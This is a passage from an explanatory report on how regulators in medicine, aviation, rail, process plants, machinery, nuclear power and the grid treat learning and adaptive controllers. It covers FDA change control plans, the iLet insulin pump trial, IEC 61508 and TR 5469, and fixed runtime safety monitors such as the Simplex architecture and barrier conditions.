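The FDA proposed to review some changes in advance. In its first application, a maker could describe what the algorithm might become, which the FDA called a "region of potential changes", and submit a protocol for making and testing each change. For changes inside the region, the maker would only need to keep a record in its files. It would also monitor the product in use and report to the FDA periodically.

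Some changes were too large to make under a pre-approved plan. The FDA gave the example of software that uses skin images to manage scar healing. Its maker could not use such a plan to turn it into a melanoma detector, whose errors could be fatal.

The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to carry out the whole scheme. Congress granted them in December 2022, in a law that covers all kinds of devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the maker of an approved device does not need to file a supplementary application for a change that follows an authorised plan, provided the device remains safe and effective.

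### What a plan contains

The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and issued a new edition with the same three-part plan in August 2025. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the newer edition also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios. The guidance is not binding, but a maker must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the maker departs from the plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it.

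The first part, the *description of modifications*, lists each planned change. The 2024 edition recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test, such as better accuracy from retraining, compatibility with another manufacturer's scanner, or improved performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered. The maker also states how often it will update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every device will get the same one.

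The second part, the *modification protocol*, explains how the maker will carry out each change:

- It describes how the maker will collect new data and keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
- It identifies what the maker may retrain and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or signs of drift.
- It sets the tests and the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails for a reason connected with the planned change, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
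- It covers installation, notices to users, monitoring and, where applicable, a way to return to the previous version.

The third part, the *impact assessment*, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two individually harmless changes might interact badly, for instance if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other gives it noisier signals.

A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it should normally not change the approved indications, which are the conditions and patients the device is for. The FDA was more permissive in 2019, when it suggested that a plan might extend a device to a new group of patients. The 2024 edition lists the use of data from patients outside the original population as an example of a change that needs a new application.

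### An intensive-care alarm

One example in the guidance is software that analyses intensive-care patients' heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The maker's plan requires a significant fall in false alarms, while sensitivity, the share of real events that the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original version's.

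The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of events and the margin is two percentage points, so the maker must show that the new version detects at least 88%. In a test on 1,000 real events, the new version detects 895. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

0.895 ± 1.96 × √(0.895 × 0.105 / 1,000) = 0.895 ± 0.019

The lower end is 87.6%, so the new version fails, even though its measured sensitivity is only half a percentage point below the original's. With 2,000 events and the same detection rate, the lower end would be 88.2% and the new version would pass. If false alarms had also fallen significantly, the maker could update the labelling, tell users, record the change and release the new version without asking the FDA.

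In a second scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this under the plan because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The maker has to submit a new application, even though the software has improved.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, because small losses add up. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within two percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could reduce it from 90% to 80%.

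Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing this test. If a maker tries 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A device that retrained itself nightly would make 365 attempts a year. If the maker reuses the same test data, developers also gradually learn what it contains. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

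### Automatic updates

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers "continuous learning", in which software makes and installs its own changes. The FDA says it will consider plans for such updates, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's experience with similar plans. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic changes, and recommends that they discuss these plans with its reviewers before applying.

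This approach is more permissive than the FAA's position on aircraft, but it gives manufacturers no method for showing that automatic updates are safe. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan does not give unrestricted permission for autonomous learning.

A plan can also allow different updates in different places. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings to work better for patients with a particular disorder at particular hospitals. A good record at one hospital may then not apply to the version used at another, as with trains that each learn from their own route.

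### How many devices have a plan?

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

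Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices cleared with plans in 2025. Together these make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues counted for all devices over three years. Inconsistent public records may partly explain the difference. For nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. The true share is uncertain, but by all these counts most AI devices have no plan.

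At least one maker has used its plan to update a program. The program, Fibresolve, is locked and helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, never both, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

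That update replaced one frozen version with another, which seems to be how makers use these plans. The radiology plans mostly covered retraining, wider compatibility and optimisation. Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation, and that even changes within an authorised scope need controlled validation. None of these surveys is reported to have found a plan that lets a device retrain itself while in use.

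### Critics and recalls

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity", since plans let makers improve devices quickly, and say the barriers to using them are still unidentified. Other critics worry about what the plans omit. The public summaries of the radiology plans included neither continuous performance monitoring nor the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, so a hospital cannot tell from them when the maker would act.

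Afdideh and colleagues criticize American and European rules for not specifying which measurements should trigger an update or how much deterioration is acceptable. The EU's AI Act has a clause on planned changes, but no European rule yet creates an equivalent of the FDA's plan. They built software to make these decisions and tested it on a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After seven rounds of retraining, the last two on data chosen to cause trouble, the program's sensitivity had fallen from 72.3% to 70.2%. That was above the fixed safety floor, but the drop of 2.1 percentage points exceeded the permitted 1.5, so the software sent the new version to clinicians for review. In the next round it approved a version with an even lower sensitivity, 69.7%. The thresholds were only illustrative, but the result suggests that a regulator would have to examine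 the rules for accepting updates as closely as the model.

Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues that equivalence, the idea behind the 510(k) route, is "fundamentally incompatible" with machine learning, and that the FDA should stop regulating medical AI as a device. This objection applies more to the first clearance than to later updates. Under a plan, the maker compares a product with its own earlier version on tests chosen in advance, which makes sense for a trained model. The law also prevents small changes from accumulating across products. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan.

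Showing that an update is no worse than the original is of little use if nobody tested the original properly. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered trials for only 0.3% of cleared AI tools in radiology, the specialty with the most devices.

AI devices cleared without reported clinical validation seem more likely to be recalled. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls, involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost function for 44. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for manufacturer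 type, specialty and clearance period, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

This is an association, and makers that skip clinical tests may differ in other ways. Devices from publicly traded companies had an even larger increase in the odds, 5.9 times. Lee and colleagues did not compare learning devices with locked ones, and hardly could have, because almost every device on the market was locked. Their results do show that locking an algorithm does not make it reliable. Such a study would miss most slow deterioration because, as Afdideh and colleagues note, drift does not count as a reportable adverse event.

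### Insulin pumps that adapt

Insulin pump makers were already selling controllers that adapt to each patient while makers of image-reading software were waiting for rules on continuous learning. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, and too little leads to a dangerous build-up of acids called ketoacidosis. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin about every five minutes and adjusts the pump.

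Many automated insulin-delivery systems rely on settings that a doctor chooses, while others estimate some of those settings from the patient's data. The Omnipod 5, for example, updates its estimate of the patient's daily insulin need each time the patient changes the disposable pump, about every three days.

The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, goes further. The patient enters only a body weight, and the system works out the rest from glucose readings and the insulin it has given. It adjusts three things:

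- *Background insulin*, the steady supply that the body needs between meals, follows the patient's recent requirements.
- *Corrections* are extra doses that the system calculates every five minutes when glucose is too high or rising.
- *Meal doses* depend on a simple announcement, such as "usual" breakfast or a larger or smaller one. The system aims to give about three-quarters of the insulin for that meal at once and leaves the rest to the corrections. If usual breakfasts have been needing eight units, the first dose moves towards six.

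The iLet's engineers fixed its formulas and the list of quantities that may change. The patient or doctor selects a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre, and the system cannot set its own. It limits further doses by tracking insulin that it has delivered but that has not yet acted, and it cuts delivery when glucose falls. The iLet is therefore a bounded adaptive controller, although its bounds come more from this structure than from a single permitted range for one gain.

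The adaptive program does not need a change control plan to adjust a patient's doses, because those adjustments are part of what the cleared program does. The FDA cleared it in May 2023, before authorising the first plan that Dabek and colleagues counted. A plan becomes useful when the maker wants to change the program itself. Innolitics, a consultancy, describes a diabetes device, apparently from the company Diabeloop, that has a plan for future software updates.

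### The iLet trial

The Bionic Pancreas Research Group published the iLet's main trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. The group randomly assigned 219 people with type 1 diabetes to the iLet and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a continuous glucose sensor. The trial ran for 13 weeks at 16 American centres, and participants were 6 to 79 years old.

The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. After adjustment, the difference was 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). People using the iLet also spent about 2.6 more hours a day in the recommended glucose range and no more time with very low glucose.

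The evidence on rare emergencies is weaker. Episodes of low glucose so severe that the patient needed someone else's help occurred at a rate of 17.7 per 100 patient-years with the iLet and 10.8 with usual treatment. That is about ten episodes with the iLet and three with usual treatment, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

A rate of 17.7 per 100 patient-years is one episode in about 50,000 hours. If every episode were the controller's fault, the iLet would fail to meet even the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Because diabetes is dangerous under any treatment, the FDA instead compared the device's benefits and risks with those of the care patients would otherwise receive, as in the French rail authority's principle of non-regression.

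The trial also tested the learning program itself, including its first days with a new patient, because each iLet started from its user's body weight and adapted to that person. The researchers therefore did not have to assume that the 219 adapted controllers were identical. But 13 weeks is too short to show how the adaptation behaves over years. And the trial did not compare the iLet with a version whose settings stayed fixed, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from learning.

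### Why the FDA could clear it

The iLet's dosing software belongs to a device class that the FDA created in 2019, interoperable automated glycemic controllers. Every product in the class must meet extra requirements called "special controls". The maker must supply clinical data that represent the intended patients and a study showing that those patients can use the device safely, and must also show that treatment stays safe if the sensor or pump loses its connection. The controller may work only with suitable sensors and pumps, and it must log its commands, faults and alarms. These are mostly performance rules, and none requires fixed settings.

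Insulin dosing suits this approach because feedback arrives quickly. If the iLet gives too much, the sensor shows falling glucose within the hour, and the system can reduce the next dose before it adapts any further. Glucose is also close to the outcome that matters to the patient. For software that looks for early cancer, feedback on whether a result was right may take months, and the cases it wrongly cleared may never be reported back.

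An alarm warns the patient of low glucose. The patient can also intervene by eating sugar, disconnecting the pump or injecting insulin by hand. But a sleeping patient may miss the alarm, and nobody can take back insulin that the pump has already delivered. Stopping the pump is safe only for a short time, because a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis within hours without insulin.

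A ban on devices learning while in use would have kept the iLet off the market despite the trial. Patients could still have used pumps with fixed settings, but they or their doctors would have had to adjust the settings themselves.

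## What rules cover learning controllers in other infrastructure?

The FDA could judge the iLet by its results because the device doses insulin all day. A controller that shuts down an overheating boiler may go ten years without acting, so a similar trial would record almost nothing. Regulators of factories, refineries, power stations and grids therefore depend heavily on standards for how engineers design such equipment. Many of these standards derive from IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels. Process plants use one of these, IEC 61511, and machine builders use another, IEC 62061.

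### One row in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508 has a table of design techniques, and one row reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". In a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997) made no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and rated it "not recommended" (NR) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition keeps the row.

Many engineers read the row as covering all AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says the 2010 edition does not recommend AI at any level above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) says that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures, and that standards like it delay cleaner energy technology, such as AI that cuts emissions from coal-fired power stations.

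The standard's own explanation of the row is much narrower. IEC (2000) describes AI that forecasts faults from trends, corrects them, and supports maintenance and supervision. The AI's rules might come directly from the specification, so that engineers can check them against it. IEC cites a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems. Expert systems typically apply rules that people wrote, which makes them designed controllers. Read literally, the row discourages some designed controllers and does not mention a neural network that detects people near a robot.

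The caution about fault correction is reasonable. If a boiler's pressure sensor fails, a conventional safety system discards the reading and shuts the boiler down. A fault-correcting program might instead estimate the pressure from the temperature and steam flow, and keep the boiler running. If the estimate is too low, the boiler could burst. The AI entry refers readers to a warning elsewhere in the standard that safety systems should normally discard faulty data instead of trying to correct it.

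The literal reading is therefore better, although it gives a developer less freedom than it seems to, because a neural network outside this row must still satisfy the rest of the standard, including traceable requirements and thorough tests of the code. On either reading, a developer can still use a technique rated NR by documenting the reason. Rail's old software standard had a similarly narrow entry, but CENELEC has replaced that standard with one that names machine learning.

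The next edition of IEC 61508 may settle the question. In January 2024, a joint committee of IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It lists the AI row as under review for future editions of the standard, in coordination with the committee's own work on AI.

### Rules about changes

IEC 61508's rules on modifications are a greater obstacle to learning in service than its row on AI. In the 1997 draft, IEC highly recommends at every SIL that developers analyse the impact of a software change and recheck the changed module. At SIL 3 and 4 it also highly recommends revalidating the complete system. At those levels, a boiler controller that adjusted its weights every minute would need 1,440 full-system validations a day. Its maker could avoid them only by arguing, as an aircraft maker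 might, that the weights are operating data.

A learning controller would also be hard to qualify under the standard's route for software with a good service record. IEC lets developers rely on existing software if it has run for at least a year, in different applications, without any safety-related failure. They must also show that other failures are rare, using the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours. Showing a failure chance below one in 100 per demand with 95% confidence takes 300 failure-free demands, and showing one below one in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence takes about 690,000. The developers must document the exact version of every component, so a controller that learned separately at each plant could not build up such a record.

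A neighbouring row on "dynamic reconfiguration" has the same ratings as the AI row and might also cover learning in service. IEC, like CENELEC, describes dynamic reconfiguration in terms of recovery from faults. But the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces TR 5469 unchanged, gives a robot that adjusts its own weights as an example, and treats regular updates under a managed process separately. That reading stretches IEC's description, but it would make learning in service NR from SIL 2 upwards without affecting frozen networks. This row is also under review.

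### How TR 5469 sorts AI

TR 5469 proposes a classification that depends on how the AI affects safety. Its limits on learning are strict:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions, for example a diagnostic tool | No |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | No |
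| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Possible |

Level C extends the restriction beyond safety systems. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a boiler's shutdown system fails once in every 1,000 demands, and the ordinary controller lets the pressure reach the danger point once in ten years. An accident occurs about once in 10,000 years. If a learning controller saves fuel by running closer to the limit and triggers five shutdowns a year, an accident occurs about once in 200 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. Under this classification, any process controller that could have such an effect should not learn in service.

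A separate scale describes how well engineers can assure the technology:

- *Class I* covers AI that developers can build and review with existing safety standards. It includes simple models whose parameters engineers set by hand, and may include learned models simple enough for engineers to analyse fully.
- *Class II* covers AI that existing standards cannot fully handle, but for which developers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
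- *Class III* covers AI for which nobody yet knows adequate methods.

One product can contain components of different classes. The code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. For a Class II network that detects people, developers can also make the requirement measurable. They cannot list every form a pedestrian might take, such as a person in a wheelchair. But existing standards for protective sensors break person detection into smaller functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels. Engineers can test those functions whether or not the software is AI.

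TR 5469 is less consistent about learning than its table suggests. The table allows only "static" learning, completed during development, at levels A to C. Elsewhere, TR 5469 recommends only that developers consider self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at those levels. It also suggests that systems should ideally detect drift and adapt to it. The introduction gives the usual reason for caution, which is that a system moves away from the behaviour engineers tested as it keeps changing. It also warns of random exploration, in which a program tries unfamiliar actions to learn from the results. This is especially dangerous if the program is connected to a hazardous process.

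TR 5469 also defines an AI model broadly, as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system or process, and gives linear functions as an example. A bounded adaptive controller that fits one number in a linear formula arguably meets that definition. If it does, the table would exclude it from safety functions along with an open-ended learning network.

### Does the classification fit a controller?

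Ladkin objects that TR 5469 describes AI as a source of answers. In the wording that Ladkin quotes, a model contains the knowledge, and an ordinary algorithm uses it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm plays much the same role as a software library, so engineers can often check it with existing methods. In an adaptive flight controller, however, the neural network is part of the controller and its output is a command to the aircraft's control surfaces, so a wrong output can cause harm directly.

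The published text weakens part of this objection. It divides AI into a model and its parameters instead of a model and an algorithm, which fits a neural network and its weights quite well. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output. But TR 5469's main diagram runs from data through learning to an output and, according to a note, omits the feedback loops of systems that "change the real-world situation", as every controller does. Ladkin's wider conclusion that electrotechnical standards do not adequately address adaptive controllers therefore still holds.

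TR 5469 is also purely informative, so it sets no requirements for makers. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) present its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification that does set requirements. They show how it could become a European standard and then a harmonised standard, which makers can use to demonstrate compliance with EU law. They also expect certification bodies to treat technical reports and specifications as "required" in practice. If the new specification keeps TR 5469's table, the table's restriction on learning could become hard to avoid even though no legislature voted for it.

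### Process plants

A safety system in a refinery typically measures the pressure in a vessel, compares the reading with a limit, and closes a valve if the pressure is too high. Engineers can write that rule in one line, so machine learning has little to add. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside such a function only "in rare cases". They see more use for it in work that supports the safety system, such as finding conflicting assumptions in a hazard analysis or helping engineers classify equipment failures.

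For the rare cases, they propose extra steps that existing safety standards do not cover. The plant's engineers would first analyse the risks the AI introduces. They would then prepare the data, train the model, test it, and monitor its inputs and performance in operation. If performance fell, they would retrain the model offline, check it again and replace the old version. A person would supervise the monitoring and the updates. The plant would therefore use a sequence of frozen learned controllers, as in most of the change control plans for medical devices.

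British guidance gives makers more room to argue their own case. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a professional engineering body, says that makers normally show a product is safe by following recognised standards, but may argue from first principles where none exist. It finds no agreed norms for safe AI, and recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high. A maker could therefore propose a learning controller, but would have to build the whole safety argument without a standard.

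### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, comes closer than any of these standards to accepting learning in a safety function. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products from factory robots to woodworking machines. One of its annexes lists safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An example would be a protective system that learns from experience how early a robot should slow down when a worker approaches.

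The regulation allows these components but requires an independent body to assess them, whereas the makers of most machinery can assess their own products. The maker must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on its safety decisions.

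These conditions allow a bounded adaptive controller but not an open-ended learning controller. The robot could learn to start slowing down at a greater distance than the maker's minimum, but not at a shorter one.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers frozen networks. A network that stopped changing before delivery does not evolve in service, so on a narrow reading its maker would not need the independent assessment. On a broader reading, the requirement applies because the network's behaviour evolved during training. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning better, but it would exempt a camera network that nobody can trace to its requirements. The machine learning condition creates another gap, since an adaptive controller with a hand-written adjustment formula may not count as machine learning.

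### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers infrastructure more directly. According to Myklebust and colleagues' summary, its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes these components as ones that protect the infrastructure or the public but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A program that balances supply and demand on the grid might therefore fall outside the category, even though its failure could cause a blackout.

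The EU AI Act defines AI as a system that *may* adapt after deployment, so its duties apply to both frozen and learning systems. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the product after sale. None of these duties requires the maker to freeze the system.

A system that continues to learn normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes do not count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Suppose a water company installs software that closes a valve when it detects a burst pipe. If the documentation states that the software will adjust its pressure threshold within a certain range, those adjustments need no new assessment. If the software instead learned to ignore one of its sensors, the maker could not rely on this exemption.

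The AI Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's change control plan but has a weaker check. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the maker assess the system itself, so no outside body has to examine the planned changes before the system goes on sale.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the supporting standards were not ready. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

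### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have chosen to apply their existing software requirements to AI. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) gives the common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including Britain, Canada, China and South Korea. It states that its positions "remain applicable" to AI and machine learning. The document concentrates on the most critical systems, such as those that shut down a reactor.

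The task force wants evidence of the product's characteristics, the quality of the development process, and the competence of the staff. It considers testing the finished code insufficient. At the start of a project, the operator and the regulator must agree on what evidence the operator will produce and how it will show that the system is safe. A developer may propose alternatives to the common requirements, but the task force warns that these could be hard to justify.

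Its definition of software includes "all data determining the execution of calculations", which would cover a network's weights. The developers of the helicopter weight estimator could manage its network's weights separately from its code, but a nuclear developer would have to treat both as software. A controller that updated its own weights would therefore be changing its software while the reactor ran. The document does not explicitly exclude frozen networks or learning in service, but a learning controller would have great difficulty complying with ordinary change control.

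The document is not law, and national requirements may be stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes part in the meetings and publishes the text as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

### Cyber-security agencies and the grid

Cyber-security agencies distrust changing controllers for a different reason. Operators need to know what normal behaviour looks like to notice an attack. In December 2025 the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several allied agencies published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and advises operators to consider whether they need AI at all, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to prepare a way of running the plant if the AI fails. The agencies are particularly wary of letting large language models make safety decisions.

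In North America, the electricity-reliability body NERC writes standards that become mandatory once regulators approve them. Its standard CIP-010 requires operators of the more important grid control systems to keep a baseline record of installed software, including versions, and to authorise and document any change from it. NERC wrote this rule for security, not machine learning, so it does not settle whether new weights count as new software. If they do, a continuously learning controller would need continuous authorisation. Otherwise, its behaviour could change completely without any change to the baseline record.

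Grid equipment can often adapt to changing conditions without learning. A protective relay disconnects a power line after a short circuit. Many relays store several groups of settings that engineers calculated in advance, and switch between them when the network changes. Such a relay is a designed controller, like an aircraft's gain table, so a ban on learning in service would not affect it.

### Seven sectors compared

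All seven sectors allow designed controllers in safety functions. They differ most on bounded adaptive controllers. European machinery law and American medical-device practice can allow these, but aviation has no agreed way to approve them. The entries for process plants follow TR 5469, which is non-binding guidance.

| Sector | Frozen learned | Bounded adaptive | Open-ended learning | Status of the rule |
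|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Case by case; up to level C in the draft standard | No agreed route | No agreed route | Law sets performance; methods are in guidance and a draft standard |
| Rail (Europe) | Not recommended from SIL 1, but possible with a written reason | Unclear | Not recommended from SIL 1; French guidance also asks for freezing | Standard and guidance |
| Medicine (US) | Yes | Yes, as in the iLet | Only changes within an authorised plan | Law and guidance |
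| Machinery (EU) | Yes; need for independent assessment unclear | Yes, within the maker's safety limits | No | Law, from January 2027 |
| Process plants | Possible with additional methods | No, if it counts as AI | No | Standard and guidance |
| Nuclear | No specific ban; ordinary software requirements apply | No specific route | No specific route | Guidance, alongside national law |
| Grid | Yes, with high-risk duties in the EU | Yes in the EU, if the maker planned the changes; unclear in North America | Unplanned substantial changes need a new assessment in the EU; unclear in North America | Law in the EU, from December 2027; mandatory standards in North America |

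## Can a fixed safety monitor make a learning controller acceptable?

A regulator that distrusts a learning controller can still let it operate the machine and assign safety to a second, simpler component that never learns. This *fixed safety monitor* checks how close the machine is to a dangerous limit and overrides the controller before the machine reaches it.

Rail engineers call a fixed safety monitor a safety bag. EN 50716 recommends safety bags from SIL 1 to SIL 4, in the same table that discourages machine learning. CENELEC describes a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, which ensures "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". It would not intervene if a train crawled along an empty line at walking pace, because the train would be slow but safe.

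### The Simplex architecture

Most designs of this kind follow the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous machines and for updating controllers while a machine runs, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three parts:

- The *complex controller* normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe.
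- The *backup controller* performs less well, but engineers have usually verified that it keeps the machine safe.
- The *monitor* applies a switching rule that determines when the backup takes over. Engineers must design this rule separately for each machine.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a Simplex monitor is meant to limit the complex controller's authority, not to verify the controller. The monitor restricts what the machine does but leaves the controller free to adapt, whereas the gain limits on the Space Launch System restrict how far the controller can adapt.

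Engineers disagree about how much they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switch. Another school accepts an unverified backup and checks its plans while the machine runs. Before a command takes effect, the monitor predicts where the machine would go if it executed the command and then followed the backup's plan. If the whole path is safe, the monitor accepts the command and stores the plan. Otherwise, the machine follows the last stored plan.

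*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design of the second kind. In its simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Both controllers could therefore be learned, but the monitor then needs a trustworthy model of the aircraft to make its predictions.

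### A train that stops whatever its controller has learned

Suppose a learning controller drives a train at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and gradually learns when to coast to save energy. Equipment along the track tells a separate monitor how much of the line ahead is clear. The brakes are guaranteed to slow the train by at least 0.8 metres per second every second, so the train can stop within

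40² / (2 × 0.8) = 1,000 m

The brakes may take two seconds to respond, and the train covers another 80 m in that time. The monitor therefore brakes as soon as the clear distance falls below 1,080 m.

The clear distance shrinks continuously as the train advances, so it must reach 1,080 m before any smaller value. At that point the monitor takes over, and the train needs at most 1,080 m to stop. This argument doesn't depend on the controller's weights, so no update to them can make it false. An assessor can check it once, even if the controller changes every minute. The monitor's hardware and software still need the usual evidence, but they stay the same while engineers collect it.

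The argument depends on the controller being unable to interfere after the monitor acts. If the controller applied full power during the two-second delay and accelerated the train by 0.5 metres per second every second, the train would be travelling at 41 metres per second when the brakes took hold. It would need about 1,132 m to stop, including the distance covered during the delay. The monitor must therefore cut the motor power immediately, or engineers must add the extra 52 m to the threshold.

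The braking guarantee matters even more. If wet leaves reduced the braking to 0.6 m/s², the train would need about 1,413 m to stop and would overrun by 333 m, however well the controller had learned.

### Barrier conditions

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to other machines by defining a quantity *h* that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. For a train with clear distance *d*, speed *v*, guaranteed braking *b* and delay τ, it is

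*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*τ

The monitor then allows only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

where *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the limit, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it can never drop below *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after time *t*, so it never becomes negative.

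When the train travels at a steady 40 metres per second, *h* falls by 40 m every second. With α at 0.05 per second, the condition allows this until *h* reaches 800 m, when 1,880 m of track is clear, and then requires gentle braking. With α at 0.5 per second, braking begins when 1,160 m of track is clear and builds up much faster. Raising α therefore gives the learning controller more freedom but makes the ride less smooth.

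A barrier works only if the machine can always meet its condition. At *h* = 0 and 40 metres per second, the condition requires the train to slow by about 0.77 metres per second every second, which is just within the guaranteed 0.8. If the engineers had left *v*²/(2*b*) out of *h*, the monitor would not have intervened until the train was too close to stop.

### The aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this architecture into a design standard for drones, F3269, which may also suit some crewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) calls the unverified part a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". It sets two boundaries. The recovery function activates when the aircraft crosses the inner one, the trigger threshold, and the safety system has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one. For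 the train, the inner boundary is 1,080 m of clear track and the outer one is zero.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also determine the system's coverage, the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. If a drone's monitor can detect a loss of control at any height but its parachute needs 50 m to open, coverage begins at 50 m, and the drone may not rely on the system below that.

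The monitor and the recovery function may use only data that engineers have shown to be trustworthy. An input manager checks raw readings before passing them on, for example by comparing several sensors or testing whether a change is physically possible. The monitor, switch, recovery function and input manager must all meet the assurance level required for the hazard.

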